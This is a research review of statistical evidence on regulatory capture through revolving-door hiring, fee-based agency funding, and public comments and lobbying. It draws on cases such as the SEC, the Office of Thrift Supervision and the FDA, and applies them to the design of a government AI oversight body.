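About 63 percent of all applications led to a patent. Examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than applications from other firms, depending on the method. The smallest estimate compares each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusts for each firm's success rate with other examiners, so a generous examiner or a firm with unusually good clients can't explain it.

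Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked for signs that examiners were trying to please possible employers. Examiners who later left were more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which they might have considered joining. Their generosity toward the future employer itself averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who left also favoured firms near their old colleges, where former examiners tend to find work, while those who stayed in government showed no such preference. Because examiners choose a college before they see any applications, the quality of these firms' work is unlikely to explain the preference.

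The patents granted to future employers also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than others, a common sign of lower quality.

The estimate for actual employers rests on few cases, however. Leaving out applications from firms that later hired the examiner shrinks Tabakovic and Wollmann's sample by only about 170. A gap of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points on 170 applications amounts to roughly 15 to 20 extra patents. Leniency toward firms that examiners might have joined affected many more applications, but had a smaller effect on each.

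Later patents also cited the work of departing examiners 6 to 9 percent more often overall than that of their colleagues, so a ban on such moves could deprive the office of some of its better staff. The results do not show that the law firms encouraged any favours. An examiner can avoid annoying a possible employer without being prompted, and this would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires deliberate effort by industry.

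### Toughness as a qualification

Lawyers at the SEC, the securities regulator, mostly followed the opposite pattern. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who handled 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them later joined private law firms. deHaan and colleagues judged how tough the lawyers had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

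SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but their cases were no more or less likely than their colleagues' to lead to criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The differences were larger for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, which had the most use for an insider's knowledge or contacts. For each additional case in the sample that the new employer had defended, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4 percent more likely. If these firms had been rewarding leniency, the lawyers they hired should have had weaker enforcement records.

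There were exceptions. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, later joined specialist firms. It was also sometimes weaker when a lawyer's new employer already had many former SEC staff.

The study covers only cases that the SEC filed, so it leaves out investigations that were quietly dropped. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before a case reached litigation. The omission is serious because dropping a case may be the most valuable favour an enforcement lawyer can do for a company, and the least likely to leave a record.

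Evidence on bank regulators also favours the expertise theory. Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They found that more people both joined and left the agencies in the states and years with the most severe enforcement. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer should have left for the private sector at those times. But these figures cover whole agencies and don't show which employees left. Banks under pressure need staff who understand what regulators want, and they could have hired the lenient ones.

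Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what former regulators did for the companies that hired them. In their sample of 994 listed financial firms, 31 percent had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Investors may have expected either better management or useful connections at the agency.

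The firms' later behaviour suggests better management. They borrowed less, and in the quarter after the hire, share-price swings unrelated to the wider market shrank by about 7.5 percent of the average. Shive and Forster found little evidence that regulators took less action or imposed lower fines in the two years before or after a hire, though the study covered only public penalties.

### Payment for contacts

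Lobbying firms hire people from Congress as well as from agencies, and the value of contacts is easier to isolate for the congressional hires. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell by 24 percent, immediately and for the long term. The fall was larger for more senior senators. The lobbyist knew as much about making laws as before, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access to the senator.

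Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a draft in which the drop in lobbyists' revenue also appears after a small number of unexpected Senate departures. This makes it less likely that the drop comes from other changes that coincide with a senator's departure, such as a bad election for the lobbyist's party. In a column that year, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used a slightly smaller estimate of 20 percent, which they put at $177,000 a year.

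These figures measure what clients paid, not what they got in return, and the senators may have given their former staff only a hearing. Still, clients pay for contacts in Congress, where no regulator is involved. If a country decides against an AI regulator, companies could still hire people who know the legislators and presidential advisers who would make AI policy in its place.

### Whether job restrictions change decisions

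American restrictions mostly limit what former officials may do, not whom they may work for. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that these laws focus on attempts to influence former colleagues. Under the main federal statute, officials may never contact their old agency on an employer's behalf about matters they personally handled. Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact it about any official matter. They may still take the job and advise new colleagues, who can contact the agency themselves.

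State revolving-door laws provide a natural experiment because states adopted them at different times. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 to test whether the laws made utility commissioners less generous to power companies. The laws covered public employees in general, so states probably didn't adopt them because of electricity prices.

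Law and Long found no measurable effect over all the years after adoption combined. In the year-by-year results, prices for industrial customers were 5 to 9 percent lower during the first four years, but the difference then faded. Prices for households and shops did not measurably change. The law's temporary effect on industrial prices may be smaller than these figures suggest, because those prices were already about 3 to 4 percent lower in these states in the five years before the law, although the earlier gaps could be due to chance.

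Law and Long suggest that commissioners eventually had to let companies recover rising costs, or that the companies found other ways to influence them, such as contributing to campaigns. They also note that large industrial customers were well organised and perhaps remained free to hire former commissioners. If so, the laws temporarily moved influence from one industry to others, and households gained nothing.

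Clearer evidence comes from the SEC, whose senior staff were exempt from the one-year restriction until 2013. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that after the exemption ended, enforcement increased among SEC lawyers paid enough to be covered by the restriction. The leniency theory predicts this increase, while the expertise theory predicts that lawyers with less to gain from a private job would make less effort.

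This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the SEC lawyers who left had been the tougher ones. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also found that regulators who later left for industry enforced rules more strictly than those who stayed. But these findings compare different people, while the change at the SEC altered the incentives of lawyers already working there. Private firms might hire the most capable prosecutors, and those prosecutors might have been even tougher without the prospect of a private job. The two SEC studies also measure different things. A lawyer could win large damages in every case and still bring fewer cases.

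### Staying below the salary threshold

The federal cooling-off period applies to officials whose basic pay reaches a set level, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to keep private-sector job options open can therefore avoid the rule by turning down a raise or promotion. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for signs of this in almost 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021. In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, unusually many people earned just under the threshold and unusually few earned just over it.

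An estimated 49 percent of officials in these agencies responded to the threshold, accepting about $6,400 less in pay to stay below it. At the SEC, salaries clustered just below the threshold only after the exemption ended, which strongly suggests that the rule caused the clustering. Officials who stayed just below the threshold were also more likely to leave government and, if they left, to become lobbyists.

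The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. The share of officials who responded is 49 percent in one version of the paper by Kalmenovitz and colleagues and 32 percent in another.

In their simplest model, the share of pay that an official will give up to avoid the restriction is:

λ × θ × τ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an industry offer, θ is the ratio of industry pay to government pay, τ is the fraction of industry earnings that the restriction eliminates, r is the official's discount rate, and μ is the yearly growth in pay. Suppose an official has a 10 percent chance each year of an offer worth 1.5 times government pay, the restriction eliminates 2 percent of industry earnings, and r − μ is 5 percent. The official will give up 6 percent of current pay. If the offer is worth four times government pay, the figure is 16 percent.

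Congress created a similar loophole for its own staff. A 2007 law barred staff who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for one year after leaving. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite Cain and Drutman (2014) for evidence that the rules significantly affected congressional staff. But Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff began to cluster below the salary threshold once the law took effect.

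Staff who moved outside the rule's coverage were about two percentage points more likely to become lobbyists immediately after leaving, compared with a usual yearly rate of 1.5 percent. They also brought in more revenue in their first year of lobbying than former colleagues whom the rule covered, apparently because clients paid extra for contacts that a lobbyist could use at once. The rule may therefore have slowed the move into lobbying for the staff it covered while encouraging others to arrange their pay so that it didn't apply.

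### The cost in recruits

Restrictions can also discourage people from entering government or staying there. Law and Long studied 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. The average tenure was under seven years, but commissioners whose state barred them from later working on their old cases served about three years less than the others. They were also 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. The sample is small, and the states may have differed in other ways. A companion study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise.

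A less knowledgeable commissioner has to rely more on what the companies say, so a law that removes one source of influence may strengthen another.

By March 2025, 39 states had adopted laws restricting legislators from lobbying after they leave office, according to the Cato Institute. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) used the different adoption dates to study the laws' effects in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*. The laws cut the share of legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years of leaving from 9.4 percent to about 4 percent. They also reduced the number of new candidates by about 15 percent and made incumbents 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election.

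Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect smaller changes for federal officials. Their model predicts that extending the one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. These effects are small partly because officials can stay below the threshold, so the model provides little evidence about a rule that nobody could avoid. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that better internal management of agencies may do more than longer restrictions.

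### Staff for AI oversight

Governments that test frontier models recruit from the companies they test and lose staff to them. Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Michael Kratsios left his post as the US government's chief technology officer and became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to run the White House's science and technology office.

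In October 2025, Rishi Sunak, who had set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs advised him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office, but it could not enforce its advice.

None of these moves is evidence of favours, and four careers can't show which theory fits AI. Evidence from outside AI on people who enter government from industry is also mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and other lawyers. They cite two older studies in which members of the Federal Communications Commission with industry experience were more supportive of the industry, but add that political party could explain the difference.

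Leniency would be harder to detect in AI than at the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated many other firms. An AI tester who wants to keep working on the most capable models has only a handful of possible employers. If the tester were equally lenient with every developer to please them all, comparing developers would not reveal it. The small number of employers also makes it difficult to bar officials from testing companies they hope to join, because a tester looking for work across the industry could not test any of them.

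The expertise theory seems more plausible for technical staff than for policy officials. Developers employ people to find flaws in their own models, so a government tester who finds a serious flaw has shown the skill they want. An official who decides which tests to require has less chance to show that skill, and is more likely to be valuable to developers for knowing the people who write the rules.

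A strict rule is expensive because developers can pay much more than government. If a tester earning $180,000 in government could earn $720,000 at a developer, a one-year ban on working for any developer would cost the tester up to $720,000, or four years of government pay. Many skilled people would refuse to join on those terms, especially those who work for a developer and want to return. The government could pay departing testers their salary during the ban. If ten left each year, this would cost $1.8 million, almost a fifth of the American centre's $10 million budget, and each would still lose up to $540,000.

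A ban on contacting former colleagues would restrict testers less than policy officials, because testers could still take a technical job at a developer the day after leaving, while a policy official's contacts are a larger part of what an employer would be paying for. To be effective, the ban would have to apply by role instead of salary. Industry pay is so high that officials would have an even stronger reason than those at the SEC to stay just below a salary threshold, and a junior tester who had studied a developer's unreleased model might never reach it. The ban would also have to cover behind-the-scenes advice, at least on the systems and rules the official had worked on, since current federal law lets a former senior official coach a new colleague who contacts the agency.

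## Statistical studies of who pays the regulator

Officials who never plan to leave government may still go easy on a company if its payments cover their salaries. Under the economic models, this temptation is stronger if the company can reduce what the agency receives.

### Three sources of money

An agency funded by annual appropriations has to keep legislators satisfied, and a company that wants weaker enforcement can lobby them to cut the agency's budget without contacting the regulator. A compulsory user fee, which every regulated firm pays under a fixed formula, removes this opportunity. But where firms can choose their regulator, a firm that dislikes strict treatment can take its fees to another agency.

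Suppose an agency has a budget of $200 million, and one bank pays $26 million of it. If a harsh rating raises the chance that the bank will switch regulators by 20 percentage points, the rating costs the agency an expected $5.2 million a year in fees. If the bank cannot switch, the rating costs the agency nothing. The agency would still lose the $26 million by closing the bank, so even compulsory fees give it some reason to keep open a bank that pays a lot.

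In a 2021 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, half of the economic regulators had no income other than fees. Fee funding doesn't always free an agency from legislators' control. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, points out that some agencies can spend their fees only if Congress appropriates them.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks choose between a national charter and a state one. National banks pay their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). State banks pay their state's banking department, but the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also examines them at no charge (Blair and Kushmeider 2006, *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*).

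Since the mid-1990s, the two examiners have usually taken turns, visiting every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment covering 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule sets which examiner comes next, a bank can't arrange to get the more lenient one in a bad year. Each visit ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

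Federal examiners were much more likely than state examiners to lower a bank's rating, making 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

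The states' leniency seems to have done harm. The gap between state and federal ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation larger predicted a 40 percent higher likelihood of later severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the leniency caused the distress.

The role of fees is even less certain. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees each bank paid, so they used bank size as a proxy, because larger banks pay more. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 30 percent wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change charters.

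Local unemployment mattered most. A one-standard-deviation rise widened the gap by about 50 percent, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs. States that spent less on training examiners were also more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* listed capture by industry among the explanations in its 2012 draft, but by 2013 it reported no support for corruption as a cause.

Kisin and Manela (2014), in the working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, tested fees more directly. They used the formulas that set supervisory fees to separate the effect of the fee from that of a bank's size. Regulators were more lenient toward banks that paid higher fees, and those banks took more risk. Of these banking studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the fee, though it doesn't show whether fees would have the same effect on a regulator that banks couldn't leave.

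### The Office of Thrift Supervision

In 2001 the OCC complained that state banks received most of their supervision at federal expense, which gave banks a financial reason to avoid or leave the national charter. A 2006 GAO report found that a small share of banks changed between federal and state charters in any year. Some of the largest banks did switch, including JPMorgan Chase, which moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back again. But a regulator may soften its decisions to keep a bank from leaving, and a count of departures would miss this.

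Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007, after its previous federal supervisors had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. The OTS supervised savings banks, known as thrifts. It received no money from Congress, and about 90 percent of its income came from assessments on thrifts and their holding companies, according to its *Annual Report*.

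The largest thrift regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation into the bank's collapse, said in his opening statement that its fees paid for 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget (Levin, 2010). The OTS took in about $243 million in 2007, so that share would have been $29 million to $36 million. That year the agency's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email to his staff.

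Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) criticised Washington Mutual's lending standards every year from 2004 to 2008. Each time the bank promised to improve, and the agency took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed. When federal regulators issued joint guidance on risky mortgages in 2006, the OTS gave the thrifts it supervised extra time to comply. Washington Mutual had calculated that compliance would cut its lending by a third.

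The FDIC, the bank's backup supervisor, wanted stricter treatment, but the OTS refused to let it join examinations and withheld loan files. In September 2008, after more than a month of arguing for a lower rating, the FDIC downgraded the bank on its own. The OTS did the same that day, and a week later it closed the bank.

The two agencies were judging the same bank, and only the OTS depended on its fees. But the FDIC also had more to lose if the bank failed, because it insured the bank's $188 billion in deposits with a fund of about $45 billion. It could have been stricter because of this risk, not because it didn't depend on the fees. An OTS examiner gave another reason for his agency's caution, writing that it was hard to justify more than nagging while the bank wasn't losing much money. Reich had also spent 25 years as a community banker, according to the *Statement of John M. Reich* (2010),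 so an outlook shared with bankers may have played a part. Levin said only that the fees might be part of the answer.

Congress voted to abolish the OTS in 2010 and gave most of its work to the OCC. Regulators still compete for banks, since the OCC is also funded by fees and banks can still choose a state charter. But the OCC now adds a surcharge for banks that need closer supervision, so a poor rating can increase the OCC's income. Competition of this kind would also be a risk in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose for AI, which a UN panel lists among its options, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

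### Drug companies and review deadlines

In 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new medicine, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted a goal of deciding on 90 percent of ordinary applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10, and of urgent ones within six.

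Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

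A drug with troubling data might take reviewers until the deadline to approve and also cause more harm later, even if the deadline had no effect. But many such drugs would probably have been approved after the deadline, which would put them in the comparison group. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in 2012, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

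Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access to drugs under the law was worth a total of $14 billion to $31 billion, of which producers received $7 billion to $11 billion. They converted the total into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, which implies a value of $100,000 per year. They compared this gain with an upper limit of 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew.

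The estimate of the gain depends on how much buyers valued the drugs, so a popular but ineffective drug would count as a health benefit. The estimate of the harm omits drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The two studies are still compatible, because faster reviews could have saved many lives overall while the rush before each deadline let through some drugs that needed another month of work. If so, the law would leave the public better off, and more flexible deadlines would help further.

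The fees and the deadlines both began in 1992, so comparing drugs approved before and after that year can't separate their effects. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn instead compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Companies paid fees in the same way for both groups, so the deadlines seem to explain the safety problems they found. The FDA also keeps the application fee whether it approves or rejects a drug, so it loses no money by rejecting a single drug. In 2003, Carpenter and colleagues had found that reviews became faster as the FDA gained staff, whether fees or appropriations paid for the staff. Congress could probably have achieved much of the speed with ordinary funding and without strict deadlines.

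Industry has more influence over the terms of the fee arrangement. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. The current version expires in September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its drug reviewers, which weakens its position in the talks. Congressional Research Service (2019) reports critics' concern that growing reliance on fees could change the incentives of agencies such as the FDA. The review deadlines suggest how this could happen. Companies used the talks to secure faster decisions in general, which didn't require any reviewer to favour a particular drug.

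### Money outside the yearly budget

Supporters of independent funding worry more about politicians than about fees, because legislators who control an agency's budget can steer its policies, as congressional committees seem to have done with the Federal Trade Commission. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it tried to protect the agency from this pressure by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. The bureau's director requests the amount needed, up to a legal limit.

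The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation* criticises the similar independence of bank regulators, because an agency that doesn't need yearly appropriations answers less to elected legislators. Two trade groups representing payday lenders challenged the bureau's funding in court, arguing that it violated the Constitution's rule that only Congress can appropriate public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two, holding that Congress had satisfied the rule by passing a law that named the source of the money and its purpose.

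The ruling protected the bureau for less than a year. In February 2025 the Trump administration's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered its staff to stop most work. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, which led to long litigation. In July, Congress lowered the funding limit from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

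In November 2025 the administration argued that the Federal Reserve could not legally fund the bureau while the Fed was operating at a loss. A federal judge rejected this argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The bureau also planned to cut its supervisory examinations and similar checks by about half, according to Levine (2026). In October 2025 it withdrew a rule that had required non-bank lenders to disclose enforcement orders against them.

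A 2017 Atlanta Fed article noted that Congress could end a bank regulator's budget freedom at any time by passing a law. The bureau was also vulnerable because it received money only when its own head asked for it, whereas a fee that firms owed automatically would at least have kept coming in. These events show that independent funding gives little protection against a government that controls both the agency's leadership and Congress. They don't prove capture on their own, since an administration hostile to regulation might have done the same without pressure from lenders.

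### The case for compulsory fees

Among the arrangements studied, the evidence most favours a compulsory fee, set by a formula in law, with a single regulator that firms can't leave. The strongest part of the case is for removing firms' choice of regulator, because the theory is simple and the history of the OTS fits it. In the Gujarat trial, auditors also reported more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them. But the banking studies don't measure how often regulators softened a decision for fear of losing a bank, and state examiners had other reasons to be lenient.

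The evidence moderately supports keeping the amount and conditions of the fee out of negotiations with industry. The best evidence is the record of the FDA's deadlines, which covers one agency and a disputed set of drugs. None of these studies directly compares agencies that negotiate with their payers with similar agencies that don't.

The evidence is weakest on whether compulsory fees work better than appropriations. Neither has the problem of firms that can leave, and the bureau's experience shows that money from outside the yearly budget doesn't guarantee enforcement. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, has one of the better designs. Listed companies and brokers have to pay for it, while the audit firms it inspects mostly don't, and those firms can't choose another inspector. But Levine notes that its enforcement actions fell sharply in 2025 and 2026, after the government replaced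 its leadership.

A fee on frontier developers would fall on very few companies. If five developers paid equal shares, each would supply 20 percent of the regulator's budget, more than Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. A developer that couldn't choose another regulator could still threaten to move work abroad, and if the developer did so, the agency would lose a fifth of its income. A reserve fund worth two or three years of spending would make that threat less urgent, as would a law that covered any shortfall from general taxation.

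## Statistical studies of disclosure, public comment and consumer advocates

A regulator with secure funding can still hear mostly from the companies it oversees. The usual remedy is openness. American agencies invite written comments on draft rules, some publish logs of their meetings, and bank regulators publish their enforcement orders. Openness could reduce capture by making officials more careful or by alerting the industry's opponents, but it could also produce a thorough record of influence that nobody acts on.

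Researchers find it hard to tell these apart, because they can rarely study influence where an agency keeps no records. Most studies therefore show how companies fare under openness, but don't compare this with how they fare when the same agency works in secret. Bank regulation is an exception, because Congress ended the secrecy on a known date.

### Who gets results from public comments

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when business supplied a larger share of the comments.

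Daniel Carpenter, Devin Judge-Lord, Brian Libgober and colleagues (2024) examined over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened American financial regulation. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and had more success in changing the text. This doesn't prove capture, since a bank with good lawyers may find real mistakes in a draft. An agency's reply to a comment doesn't prove influence either. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

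Broad support can help a comment succeed. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* that she found agencies change rules more in response to coalitions that include different kinds of organisation. This also gives companies a reason to recruit allies who look independent.

*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the economist Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors, examined whether companies use donations to recruit non-profits as allies in rulemaking. Shortly after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments. These patterns may arise because companies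 fund groups that already agree with them. Even so, a regulator could mistake a company and its grantee for independent commenters, because commenters generally don't have to reveal who funds them.

### Evidence in comments on AI policy

Because companies know more about AI than anyone else, they might bury agencies in technical material, a tactic that Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what companies submit. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Removing mass mailings and anything under two pages left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. It found more than 80 percent of the citations in a test set that the researchers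 had marked by hand.

In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave formal arguments to their associations.

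More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 made 55 percent of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that the danger of information capture through comments comes from a small set of organisations, not from industry as a whole.

The finding is reassuring only about comments. The business category covers companies of every kind, so the finding is weak evidence about frontier developers. Counting sources doesn't measure their quality, and many of the proposals haven't led to rules, so the researchers couldn't test whether the evidence changed anything. A developer that can present unpublished safety results to officials in a meeting also has little reason to post them where rivals can read them.

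### Meetings before and after the draft

Lawyers call private communication between an official and an interested party ex parte contact. Following a series of court rulings, many federal departments largely barred such contact after the publication of a draft rule. Some, including the Department of Transportation, require a summary in the public file if it happens anyway. But while officials are still writing the draft, they can usually talk to anyone without recording it.

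*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2012) examined 19 transport rules for which agencies had invited comments before writing a draft. Researchers telephoned the commenters to ask whether they had also contacted officials privately, and 133 agreed to take part. Almost 40 percent of those who answered the question said they had. The estimated chance that the agency moved in the direction a commenter wanted was 58 percent without private contact and 82 percent with it.

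Officials may have spoken mostly to people they already agreed with, which would produce the same gap. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made 39 percent of the private contacts, and businesses made 31 percent. Businesses also rated their own influence lowest. Private contact seemed to help people who wanted an agency to drop a rule, but agencies dropped only seven of the 19 rules.

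The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has better records. After the 2008 financial crisis, it told staff to log every meeting with outsiders about the Dodd-Frank rules and put the logs online. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, collected 904 of them and tracked share prices in the minutes and hours after the Fed announced each rule. If a rule treats a company better than investors expected, the company's shares should rise almost at once.

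Shares of companies that had met Fed staff before a proposal gained about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much a share price normally moves in that time. Shares of their closest competitors that had not met the staff gained about half as much. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total to the companies that had met the staff. Companies that sent comments did no better than their closest competitors when the final rule came out. Libgober read 215 comments from listed companies and found that about three-quarters had won at least a partial concession on their first three requests. But a concession that one bank wins in a general rule often helps its rivals too.

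Libgober thinks meetings are worth more because they reach the responsible staff before the staff make their main choices. In 2010 the Fed had to decide how to keep debit-card fees reasonable. Staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction. Several governors were uneasy about setting prices, 11,000 comments came in, and a bill against the rule nearly passed the Senate. The Fed raised the cap to about 21 cents but never abandoned it. Anyone who wanted a different kind of rule would have needed to persuade the staff months earlier.

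Meeting with the Fed didn't guarantee that a company got what it wanted. Visa met 11 Fed staff about two weeks after the Dodd-Frank Act became law, and both Visa and Mastercard argued that the debit-card rule should also cover newer rivals such as PayPal, but the Fed decided against it. The companies with the most to gain may also have been the most likely to ask for meetings, so Libgober is cautious about attributing the gains to the meetings. Still, the companies that met with the Fed did well even though it publicly logged the meetings, so publication may have limited their advantage but didn't remove it.

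The White House's Office of Management and Budget also reviews important rules. In the 1980s, critics complained that business groups were meeting the reviewers in secret, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered the office to log such meetings publicly. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, found in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that 65 percent of participants in the meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups.

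Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. Outsiders lobbied the reviewers on only 126 of them. For those rules, they used plagiarism software to compare the draft the agency sent to the White House with the version it published, and found that the two differed by about 18 percent on average. Each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change.

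Haeder and Yackee found no such relationship for meetings attended only by public interest groups, and they infer that these groups have less influence. Their figures don't clearly support that inference. The estimate for public interest meetings was about 5 points, which is larger than the estimate for industry but so imprecise that it could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that industry gets more from White House review partly because it attends far more meetings.

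The software also measures how much text changed, not whether the rule became weaker. In one case, drug companies lobbied the reviewers, one group asked for a delay, and the final rule gave an asthma drug an extra year. In another, a union of administrative judges objected to limits on its members' discretion, and a compulsory scheduling programme became a three-year pilot.

### What lobbying records omit

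The Fed's meeting logs list everyone in the room but include little about what the visitors wanted, and Libgober couldn't match 134 of the 904 meetings to any rule. By contrast, in most of its rulemakings, the Federal Communications Commission requires a company that speaks privately to staff to file a summary of what it argued, usually within two business days.

Lobbying reports cover Congress as well as agencies, but they contain even less about each conversation than agency logs do. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, registered lobbyists report their clients, their approximate income or spending, the bills and rules they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the official they met, give the date or say what they asked for. A report could show that a developer spent $2 million lobbying both chambers on an AI testing bill, but not whether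 the developer wanted the bill to pass.

Lobbying reports omit many people who influence policy. Someone who spends less than 20 percent of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register, which exempts most chief executives. The reports also leave out advertising aimed at voters and donations to think tanks. Totals for AI lobbying therefore measure companies' effort only roughly and don't measure its results.

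### Publishing the regulator's own decisions

In 1985 the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, proposed to publish its enforcement orders against banks. Banks warned that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the proposal, and it stalled. Congress then required all federal bank regulators to publish their orders, starting in August 1989.

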